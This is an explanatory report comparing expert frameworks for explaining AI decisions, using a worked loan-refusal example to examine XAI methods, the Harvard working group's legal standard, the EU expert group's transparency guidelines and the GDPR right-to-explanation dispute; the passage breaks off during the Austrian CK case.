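# Expert frameworks for explaining AI decisions: what each demands and how they compare

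## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is information that lets a person learn why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. That person may be someone the decision affects, such as a loan applicant or a patient, or may be a doctor who has to act on a diagnosis, a regulator, or an engineer looking for a fault. Researchers call the field explainable AI, or XAI. Since 2017, groups of lawyers, computer scientists, regulators, standards writers, doctors and bank supervisors have set out what such an explanation must contain. Their answers differ partly because they write for different readers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) includes the audience in its definition, because details that make a model's functioning clear to one reader may not make it clear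 to another. The answers also differ because even a very simple system allows several correct explanations of the same decision.

Many of the same documents also use the word "transparency", usually in a wider sense, to mean making suitable information about a system available to the people concerned. That information can include who built the system, what data they used, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

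### Why an accurate model can be unreadable

The difficulty comes mostly from machine learning, in which nobody writes the decision rules by hand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the layout and some starting weights. They feed in examples with known answers (such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid) and measure how far the network's predictions are from those answers. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Finally, the engineers test the network on examples not used in training, and if it predicts well, they usually put it to use.

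This procedure does not favour weights that a person could read, because the final test measures only prediction. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a network may spread one concept across many numbers, while a single number contributes to many concepts. Someone who opens the file finds the numbers but no statement of what the network has learned. Stein and Raidl call this prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which means not understanding how the weights developed during training and affects even designers with full access to the process.

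A black box is a model whose inner workings do not show a person how it reaches its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to follow and to functions that a company keeps secret. Jenna Burrell's list of the sources of opacity, summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), also includes the reader's lack of technical training. The right remedy depends on the source. A disclosure rule can end secrecy, and plain language helps the untrained reader, but neither makes a function with millions of weights much easier to follow.

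Researchers have reverse-engineered some networks. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how one group trained a small network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) and worked out what it had learned. They succeeded only because they recognised a structure from Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves, in the network's weights. There is still no systematic theory of how internal concepts form in large networks.

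### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model, which people can read directly, serves as its own explanation. Examples include a short decision tree or a scorecard with a handful of factors. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers a strict test he calls simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. By this test, a model's size matters as much as its type, so a linear formula with thousands of terms or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

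The alternative is to keep the complicated model and analyse it after training, which yields a post-hoc explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc methods, which concern how it behaved and why. Post-hoc methods raise a new concern about explanation accuracy (also called fidelity or faithfulness), which is how correctly the explanation reflects the way the system reached its output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in her data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, but that rule would completely misdescribe how the first model works.

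Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. For high-stakes decisions, she wants interpretable models instead. Her argument is less persuasive if interpretable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, hold the more common view that on large modern datasets the highest accuracy often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors.

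Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as credit and criminal records. Lipton notes that the US credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a fairly simple method, and gives interpretability as a reason. So readable models are practical in lending, at least, but this doesn't show that three rules could replace a large language model.

### A refused loan

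Suppose a lender computes a score

z = 0.04 × income (in £1,000s) − 5 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

and approves the loan if z is at least 0. An applicant has an income of £40,000, a debt ratio of 0.30 and one missed payment. The score is 1.6 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.7, and the lender refuses. The lender's average applicant has an income of £35,000, a debt ratio of 0.20 and, to the nearest whole number, no missed payments, which gives a score of 0.4.

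| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the difference | Single change that would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £35,000 | 0.04 × (40 − 35) = +0.2 | £57,500 or more |
| Debt ratio | 0.30 | 0.20 | −5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.5 | 0.16 or less |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −0.8 × (1 − 0) = −0.8 | None |
| Score | −0.7 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0 or more |

The formula is a global explanation because it covers the model's behaviour for every applicant. The contributions are local explanations, as are the changes that would reverse the decision, because both concern this one refusal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which give the reasons for a result, from process-based ones, which describe the design and workings behind it. An account of which past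 loans the lender used to set the three weights would be process-based.

The column of contributions is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method extends this to models that are not simple sums. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, measures how far each moves the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. For a linear formula with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and the method reduces to weight × (value − average), as in the table.

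The order in which inputs are added matters when they interact. Suppose the lender took off another 0.4 from anyone with both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 0.25. Whichever fact was added second would carry the whole penalty, so averaging over both orders gives each fact half. The contributions become −0.7 for the debt ratio and −1.0 for the missed payment. This rule comes from Shapley values in game theory, which divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution never shrinks when its effect grows.

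*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simpler model, typically a linear one with a few terms, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original case. The simpler model describes the full model only near that case, and the same inputs may matter little elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that in one message the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

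The last column of the table covers counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for automated decisions. In its example, a lender rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. A lender can find such statements without disclosing the model, by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that alters the output. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change next time.

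### Someone has to choose

All of these accounts of the refusal are true, but they would lead to quite different letters to the applicant. The differences are not due to opacity, since the formula is readable.

US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which puts the missed payment first and the debt ratio second. A lender may also compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose these people have, on average, an income of £45,000, a debt ratio of 0.20 and one missed payment, for a score of exactly 0. Now the missed payment contributes nothing, the debt ratio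 contributes −0.5, and income, which previously counted in the applicant's favour, contributes −0.2.

Counterfactuals also require a choice, because finding the "smallest change" depends on how someone decides to compare pounds with ratios. In percentage terms, the rise in income (44%) is smaller than the cut in the debt ratio (47%), though few people would find it easier to achieve. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment at all. Combining changes can also work. For example, an application with a debt ratio of 0.20 and an income of £45,000 just passes.

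Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that inputs rarely change one at a time in real life. If the debt ratio is yearly repayments divided by yearly income, a raise also lowers the ratio. With repayments fixed at £12,000, the applicant would pass at an income of £50,000, well below the £57,500 in the table. A list of principal reasons shows applicants what counted against them, while a counterfactual shows a way to succeed later. The paper's larger point is that lenders have power because they can choose between these explanations, or among the factors within them, in their own interest.

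Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work in philosophy and psychology and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they settle on one or two causes out of many. This seems right, so a framework cannot remove the need to choose which causes to give, but it can specify who chooses and for whose benefit.

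### Why expert groups stepped in

The duty to give reasons for US credit decisions dates from the 1970s. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, which describes how consumers benefit from learning why they were refused, for example because of a recent change of employment. A lender that cannot interpret its own model will find this duty hard to meet. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in May 2026 that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their model is "uninterpretable".

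Lipton retells a well-known cautionary case from medicine, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive, and checking the model's accuracy on past records would not have revealed the problem.

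In criminal justice, one concern was simple mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries on COMPAS surveys, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. Because the formula is secret, a defendant has little chance of tracing how such an error affected the result.

Lawyers disputed whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues held that it contains no legally binding right of this kind, while Barocas and colleagues report that the official EU working party on data protection read it as requiring explanations of specific decisions. On the technical side, the US defence research agency DARPA called for proposals in 2016 for a research programme on explainable AI, which began the following year. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues quote the programme's stated aim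 of helping human users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, though users in this sense do not include refused applicants.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines (87%), making it the most common principle. But they complain that each set has its own vague definition. The European Commission's expert group defined transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treated it as a means of understanding and challenging outcomes. The survey therefore shows how popular the word is, but not what a lender should put in the letter.

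The documents that try to be more definite are of several kinds and should not all be judged by the same criteria. A legal argument is meant to persuade lawmakers, and nobody can comply with it. An ethical principle names a value and leaves others to turn it into duties. A regulator's guidance advises organisations on how to meet the law. Standards, as Winfield and colleagues point out, either offer guidelines or set requirements, and an assessor can declare a system compliant only against requirements. A consensus guideline records what a panel of specialists, often doctors, could agree on, and its authority depends on who sat on the panel. The refused loan can serve as a common test for all of them, but the lack of a pass mark, which hardly matters in a legal argument, is a serious fault in a requirement.

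## The Harvard working group: when the law should require an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kortz published *Accountability of AI Under the Law* in November 2017 on behalf of a ten-member working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society. Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist, and Mason Kortz works in the law school's Cyberlaw Clinic. The group met more than a dozen times to discuss when the law should require an explanation from an AI system, what the explanation should contain, and whether engineers could supply it. They looked for answers in what US law already demands of people, and recommended that, for now, the law should hold an AI system to roughly the same standard of explanation as a person making the same decision.

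### What counts as an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kortz define an explanation as a "human-interpretable description of the process" by which a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. They use "transparency" for a general description of how a system works, including its algorithms. Transparency in this sense does not include explanation, so a lender that published its whole scoring formula would be transparent without having explained any individual decision.

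An explanation should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced the result. To do this it must answer at least one of three questions, which are easy to apply to the refused loan:

- What were the main factors? The missed payment and the debt ratio.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Yes. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 0.1 instead of −0.7, and the lender would have approved the loan.
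- Why did two similar cases come out differently? Another applicant with the same income and debt ratio got a loan because she had never missed a payment.

The questions have different legal uses. A list of factors can show whether a prosecutor took race into account. Asking whether changing one factor would change the decision helps when information has both proper and improper uses. Comparing cases tests whether a decision-maker is consistent. But requiring an answer to "at least one" question is a weak standard, because a lender could name the main factors without telling the applicant what would be enough to pass next time.

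### When people have to give reasons

Society does not demand reasons for everything, because giving them takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals ask this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. Doshi-Velez and Kortz find three conditions that mark the situations where people do owe an explanation:

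- The decision affected someone else. Investors who lose their own money owe nobody an account of their strategy, but a client whose money they lose may be entitled to one.
- Somebody could act on the knowledge that the decision was wrong, by deciding better in future or compensating the person harmed. A casino has no use for the reasoning of a gambler who wins at roulette.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may be suspect, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may be odd, as when two apparently identical people get different answers. Or the decision-maker may have an incentive to do harm, like company directors who could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

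These conditions roughly match US court procedure. Someone who sues must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy, and must then produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat the conditions as matters of degree, so a serious injury can make up for weak evidence of error.

The law otherwise varies a great deal in when it requires an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone is liable regardless of how it chose the design. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must first offer evidence of intentional bias. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one race or gender can be enough to make the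 decision-maker explain.

The refused loan clearly meets the first two conditions but fits the third less well, because one refusal is not evidence of a mistake and applicants often need the reasons before they can spot one. US credit law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal. The group comes closest to this rule when it argues that distrust of a decision-maker's incentives can justify requiring explanations in advance for a whole class of decisions. That approach seems better suited to automated lending, where one faulty formula affects every applicant.

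### Why the same standard for AI

One reason to hold AI systems to a standard similar to the one for people is that companies could escape a weaker standard's scrutiny by handing decisions to software. Under a stricter standard, developers would spend money, and perhaps sacrifice performance, to produce explanations that no law requires of a person. The group expected the right balance to change and wanted lawmakers to review it, because in 2017 there was little data on what explanations from AI would cost.

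Holding AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people still requires some preparation. A doctor who wrote nothing down can usually give reasons later if a patient sues. Nobody can do this for an AI system unless its designers arranged to store the data from each decision, so that an examiner can reconstruct and test the decision.

One objection is that people are a poor model for AI. Doshi-Velez and Kortz concede that people are "notoriously inaccurate" when they explain their decisions afterwards, and Kortz makes the same point more mildly in the Berkman Klein Center's *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*. Doshi-Velez and Kortz reply that a computer can store its steps exactly and repeat them, and isn't subject to social pressure, so AI systems don't need the protection that the law gives juries.

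This reply raises the question of why the human standard should be the limit. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so hold automated ones to an unrealistic standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. The second premise does look weak, since a bad human record could equally be a reason to demand more transparency from both. It is also easy to rerun a program on a thousand variations of a case, which nobody can do with a loan officer. Parity is easier to defend as a starting point, which is how the working group presents it.

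### Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness

Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue that engineers can meet this standard without tracing the computation inside a model, just as courts rely on a witness's explanation without tracing signals through the witness's neurons. A legally useful explanation needs two technical properties.

The first property is that the explanation is local. As with LIME, an engineer varies the inputs of one case, reruns the model and notes which ones change the result most. One person may have been refused because of payment history and another because of low income.

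The other property, counterfactual faithfulness, means that the explanation must remain accurate when the facts change. Applicants who learn they were rejected because of their income can reasonably expect approval once it rises. This requirement covers only related cases, so an explanation about a frail, elderly patient should also apply to a similar but less frail one, but need not apply to a young cancer patient.

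Both properties are measurable. For an input x, the model makes a prediction ŷ. A separate explanation system produces a human-readable rule, which gives its own prediction ỹ from x. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ equals ŷ for x and for inputs close to x. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "We refuse people with a missed payment and approve everyone else."

| Case tested | Score | Lender's model | Stated rule | Do they agree? |
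|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | −0.7 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| No missed payment | 0.1 | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Income of £45,000 | −0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| Income of £60,000 | 0.1 | Approve | Refuse | No |
| Debt ratio of 0.15 | 0.05 | Approve | Refuse | No |

The rule matches the model in three cases out of five. Whether it is locally faithful depends on whether a rise in income from £40,000 to £60,000 counts as a "small" change, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz do not set a limit. A regulator who adopted this test would have to set one, and the limit chosen could easily determine who passes.

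The same kind of probing can show whether race affected a loan decision. An examiner changes only the applicant's race and reruns the model. If the result changes, race played a part, which answers the legal question without further detail. The test would also expose the misleading rule in Rudin's rearrest example, because changing race alone would alter the rule's prediction but not the model's.

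An unchanged result is weaker evidence, because a model can reconstruct sensitive characteristics from other data. Shopping records, for example, can indicate a person's age, gender and economic status. Doshi-Velez and Kortz therefore want the law to let companies collect protected characteristics, but only to check that their systems are not using substitutes for them.

Some inputs are also hard to put into words. A model may take in pixels, or tens of thousands of medical variables, and engineers need labelled examples to connect these with terms like "hypertension". This is feasible when the law names the relevant terms in advance, but in a lawsuit the terms often emerge only after the fact. The working group suggests that a court could then draw inferences against the party that failed to keep the information, or that the two sides could agree on a substitute measure.

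### A separate system and the trade secret

Because this probing uses only inputs and outputs, the working group wants regulators to treat the explanation system as separate from the decision system. A lender could keep a complicated proprietary model and buy explanations from a specialist firm. Regulators could measure how often the explanations are faithful and require faithfulness in a certain share of cases, which would allow more complex logic in the few that need it.

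*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of kidneys from deceased donors, gives some idea of how such a division might work, though it used interpretable rules rather than a separate explanation system. A system that settled 93.5% of cases with these rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than a black-box model. About two-thirds of the increase came from a difficult group that made up only 14.2% of the kidneys, so exempting a small group of this kind could avoid much of it.

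Separation also supports the group's claim about trade secrets. A company can say which factors decided a case without publishing its model, so secrecy alone is no reason to withhold an explanation. This seems right, but a determined recipient may be able to work out the model from the explanations. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this for gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each input. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of such attacks, notes that one gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. It also reports that 10 gradient queries were enough to build a copy of an image classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted label.

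The lender in the refused-loan example is just as exposed. If it reveals that income contributed +0.2 to the score and that the applicant earns £5,000 more than average, the applicant can divide the first figure by the second to get the weight, 0.04 per £1,000, and can do the same for the other two inputs. A letter that names only the missed payment and the debt ratio reveals very little. The trade-secret claim is therefore sound for brief reasons in words, but weakens as explanations become more exact and more numerous.

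Secrecy also causes trouble for the applicant, who cannot check that the explanation came from the model that made the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cryptographic remedy. The lender first commits to a fixed set of model weights, which it keeps hidden and cannot later change. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that lets the applicant verify, without seeing the weights, that the lender ran the explanation method (here LIME) correctly on them. For neural networks, each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

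A lender can still choose whichever correct explanation suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this defeats the purpose of post-hoc explanations wherever the two sides have opposing interests. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could yield quite different feature attributions for a case on which they agreed. A lender that fears a discrimination claim will prefer a harmless explanation, and testing for faithfulness won't prevent this if that explanation is also faithful.

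Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with enough access to test the explanations should ignore them and test the model directly. The working group's race test already does this, since the examiner chooses what to vary and doesn't use the lender's account. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who controls the testing, and the objection doesn't defeat the working group's method if a court or regulator does. A letter from the lender may help someone reapply, but it is poor evidence that the lender behaved lawfully.

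### Proofs and statistics as alternatives

Doshi-Velez and Kortz compare explanation with two other ways of holding AI systems accountable. Theoretical guarantees are mathematical proofs that a system has some property, like the proofs behind encryption. They are the best option when someone can state the problem and the solution formally, which is rare. The lender could prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, because the weight on income is positive, but proving that the formula is fair would first require a formal definition of fairness.

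Statistical evidence shows how a system performs over many cases. It might show that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a loan system approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some discrimination can be detected only this way. But statistics cannot establish who was to blame for a particular decision, and collecting them can mean waiting for some harm to occur.

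Explanation is most useful when nobody can fully specify the objective in advance and the inputs may be wrong. If the applicant's missed payment was a clerical error, the proof about income would still hold and the lender's overall figures might look excellent, but a letter naming the missed payment would let the applicant dispute it.

### What explanations cost

The working group accepts that explanations take engineering time and computing power, which small companies can least afford. Companies might also choose a worse model because it is easier to explain. The group would therefore require explanations only where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Nobody needs an explanation of why a toaster judged the bread ready, but society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system if that makes it possible to verify that the system does not discriminate. Where an unexplained system makes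 fewer errors overall, the group would sometimes settle for statistical monitoring.

Researchers have since measured some of the loss in accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900, on a scale where 1 means perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 is chance. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models did only somewhat worse. It also describes a study of public policy applications that found no direct trade-off. Given these results, the trade-off the group accepted for lending looks reasonable. Loss of accuracy may not be the main obstacle to providing explanations. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), the UK's data protection regulator reported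 that the main reason given for not providing them was cost and resources.

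## The EU expert group's principle of explicability and the law that followed

In April 2018 the European Commission published an AI strategy that combined more investment with a promise of ethical and legal rules. Two months later it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and EU institutions. The European group started from fundamental rights and ethical principles, whereas the Harvard group had started from what courts already demand of people.

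The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries, 44% of them women, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Nathalie Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator. Almost half of the experts came from business. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the group's first draft, Michele Loi counted 24 business representatives, 17 academics and five people from civil society. The campaign organisation AlgorithmWatch published the response.

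The guidelines are voluntary. Smuha explains that the group wanted to go beyond another list of principles, because signing up to the guidelines could otherwise become an "empty PR-exercise". So it seems fair to judge them by whether they make clear to a developer or lender what to do.

### Explicability and transparency

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence borrowed the word "explicability" from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and credited the project in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). AI4People had sorted dozens of existing AI principles under four headings from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. It then added explicability as a fifth, to cover both whether people can understand a system and whether someone can account for what it does.

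The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, list explicability as one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Under this principle, organisations should make their processes transparent, be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people directly or indirectly affected. The group argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

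From the four principles the group derived seven more concrete requirements. One of them is transparency, which has three elements:

- **Traceability.** Organisations should document the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong.
- **Explainability.** People should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. The organisation should also be able to explain its own choices, including why it uses the system and how far the system shapes its decisions.
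- **Communication.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Those who use it should learn its capabilities and limitations, including how accurate it is.

The expert group therefore treats explainability as part of transparency, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kortz kept explanation and transparency separate. The group's explainability is also broader than their definition of explanation. It includes, for example, a lender's reasons for automating its loan decisions, which do not explain how the lender reached a particular decision.

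The group came closest to stating a right when it wrote that, where an AI system has a significant impact on people's lives, it should be possible to demand "a suitable explanation of the AI system's decision-making process". The explanation should be timely and fit the expertise of the recipient, who might be a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

A refused loan surely counts as a significant impact, but the word "suitable" leaves the lender to decide almost everything about the explanation. It could list the two factors that lowered the score most, state the income at which it would have approved the loan, or describe in general how it scores applicants. The phrase "decision-making process" arguably favours the general description, which would help this applicant least. Traceability is more definite, and would require the lender to keep the applicant's data, the version of the formula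 it used, and a record of the past loans it used to set the weights. If the missed payment turned out to be a clerical error, these records would show where the error came from.

### The fallback for black boxes

The group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" models, it proposed other measures: traceability, auditability (which lets someone assess the algorithms, data and design) and open communication about the system's capabilities. It did so on the condition that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

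This fallback is realistic about the technology, but it helps auditors, who can use logs and design documents, more than refused applicants, who mostly cannot. It also gives lenders an incentive to choose opaque models. A lender with a three-line formula has no excuse for withholding reasons, but one that buys a neural network may be able to say that reasons are unavailable and offer documentation instead. The group also did not say how to tell when an explanation is impossible. Methods such as SHAP and LIME will produce a feature attribution for nearly any model, so the practical question is usually whether the explanation is accurate enough, and the Guidelines set no threshold for that.

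The need for explicability also depends on the context and on how serious the consequences would be if the output were wrong. The group contrasts a poor shopping recommendation, which raises little ethical concern, with a system that evaluates whether a convicted person should get parole. Most systems lie somewhere in between, and because the Guidelines are voluntary, the organisation that would have to give the explanation also decides how much is at stake.

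### The objections to the draft

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments for six weeks. More than 500 people and organisations responded. Smuha reports that they generally thought it a good start but contradicted one another on several points. Some found its tone too negative about AI and others too optimistic, and the group's members were divided in much the same way.

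AlgorithmWatch's response, written mainly by Loi, criticised the draft's central idea. It argued that trusting someone often means relying on them without checking, so a document that aims at trust needs to explain why transparency should be central. It also objected that the draft didn't make clear whether people were supposed to trust the software or the companies behind it.

Loi's more practical objection was that the principles conflict and the draft gave no procedure for weighing them. Keeping all the data behind a decision makes it traceable but may harm the privacy of the people concerned. Documenting the model may expose trade secrets. Publishing the logic may help people manipulate the result, and would favour those who understand it best. Loi wanted the group to advise regulators on what to do when companies raise these arguments. He did not conclude that companies should keep algorithms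 secret.

He also pointed out that neural networks do not easily meet demands for traceability and auditability. If every AI system had to comply, most current development would be a "dead end", and businesses would be unlikely to accept the guidelines. Even meeting the demands would achieve little unless somebody had the skill, motivation and time to inspect the system, and most people depend on an expert minority to do this.

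The draft was vague about what an individual could ask for. It said that people "may request evidence of the baseline parameters and instructions" behind a decision, which sounds more like a request for technical files than for reasons. It treated explicability mainly as a precondition for informed consent, but elsewhere said that consumers consent online without thinking about it. Loi also noticed this contradiction.

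The final text differs in ways that answer some of this:

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | Five, including "do good" | Four, without a separate "do good" principle |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Main purpose of explicability | Trust and informed consent | Trust and the ability to contest a decision |
| Black boxes | No exception within the principle | Traceability, auditability and open communication as substitutes |
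| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to deal with them; ask an ethical expert | A fuller discussion of how to reason about them, but still no ranking |

The draft received over 500 responses, so these changes cannot be credited to AlgorithmWatch alone. The black-box exception meets AlgorithmWatch's objection that most current systems would violate the principle, but it does so by requiring less of them. Replacing consent with the ability to contest a decision is probably the most useful change for a refused applicant, who consented to the credit check and wants to know what went wrong.

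### From principle to checklist

The Guidelines included a trial list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations tested it from June to December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The group presented the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

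ALTAI turns the three elements of transparency into questions. On traceability, it asks whether the organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, keeps adequate logs, and continuously checks the quality of inputs and outputs. On communication, it asks whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, and whether they learn its purpose, limitations and likely error rate.

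The final section on explainability has only two questions: whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it keeps surveying them to find out if they understand. The second is a good question because it checks what people understood, not just whether they received an explanation. But both questions are about "users", who in a bank may be the loan officers rather than the applicants. The trial list also included a question about whether developers had looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. That question, which fits Rudin's case for interpretable models, is missing from the final section on explainability.

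The lender in the running example could answer yes to both questions whichever letter it sent. ALTAI is a self-assessment with no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation has to see the answers. That is reasonable for a tool meant to start a discussion among engineers, but it gives the applicant nothing to enforce. Enforceable rights come from legislation, some of which is older than the expert group.

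### The GDPR and the dispute over explanation

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018, a month before the Commission set up the expert group. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what it does with their personal data. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, paragraph 1(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

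Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not, and they had a good textual case. The regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. The phrase "envisaged consequences" suggests a decision that has not yet been made. Organisations must also give the same information, in the same words, when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, a lender must give a global explanation of how its scoring works but not a local explanation of a particular refusal.

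The opposing argument is that the information should help people contest decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it permits them, generally entitles people to contest the outcome. A general description of credit scoring is little help in contesting a particular decision. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." Regulators acted before the courts decided the question. The UK's data protection authority, for example, had published detailed guidance on explanations by 2020.

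### A refused phone contract

The case that settled most of the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient, yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She went to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court then found that the agency had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

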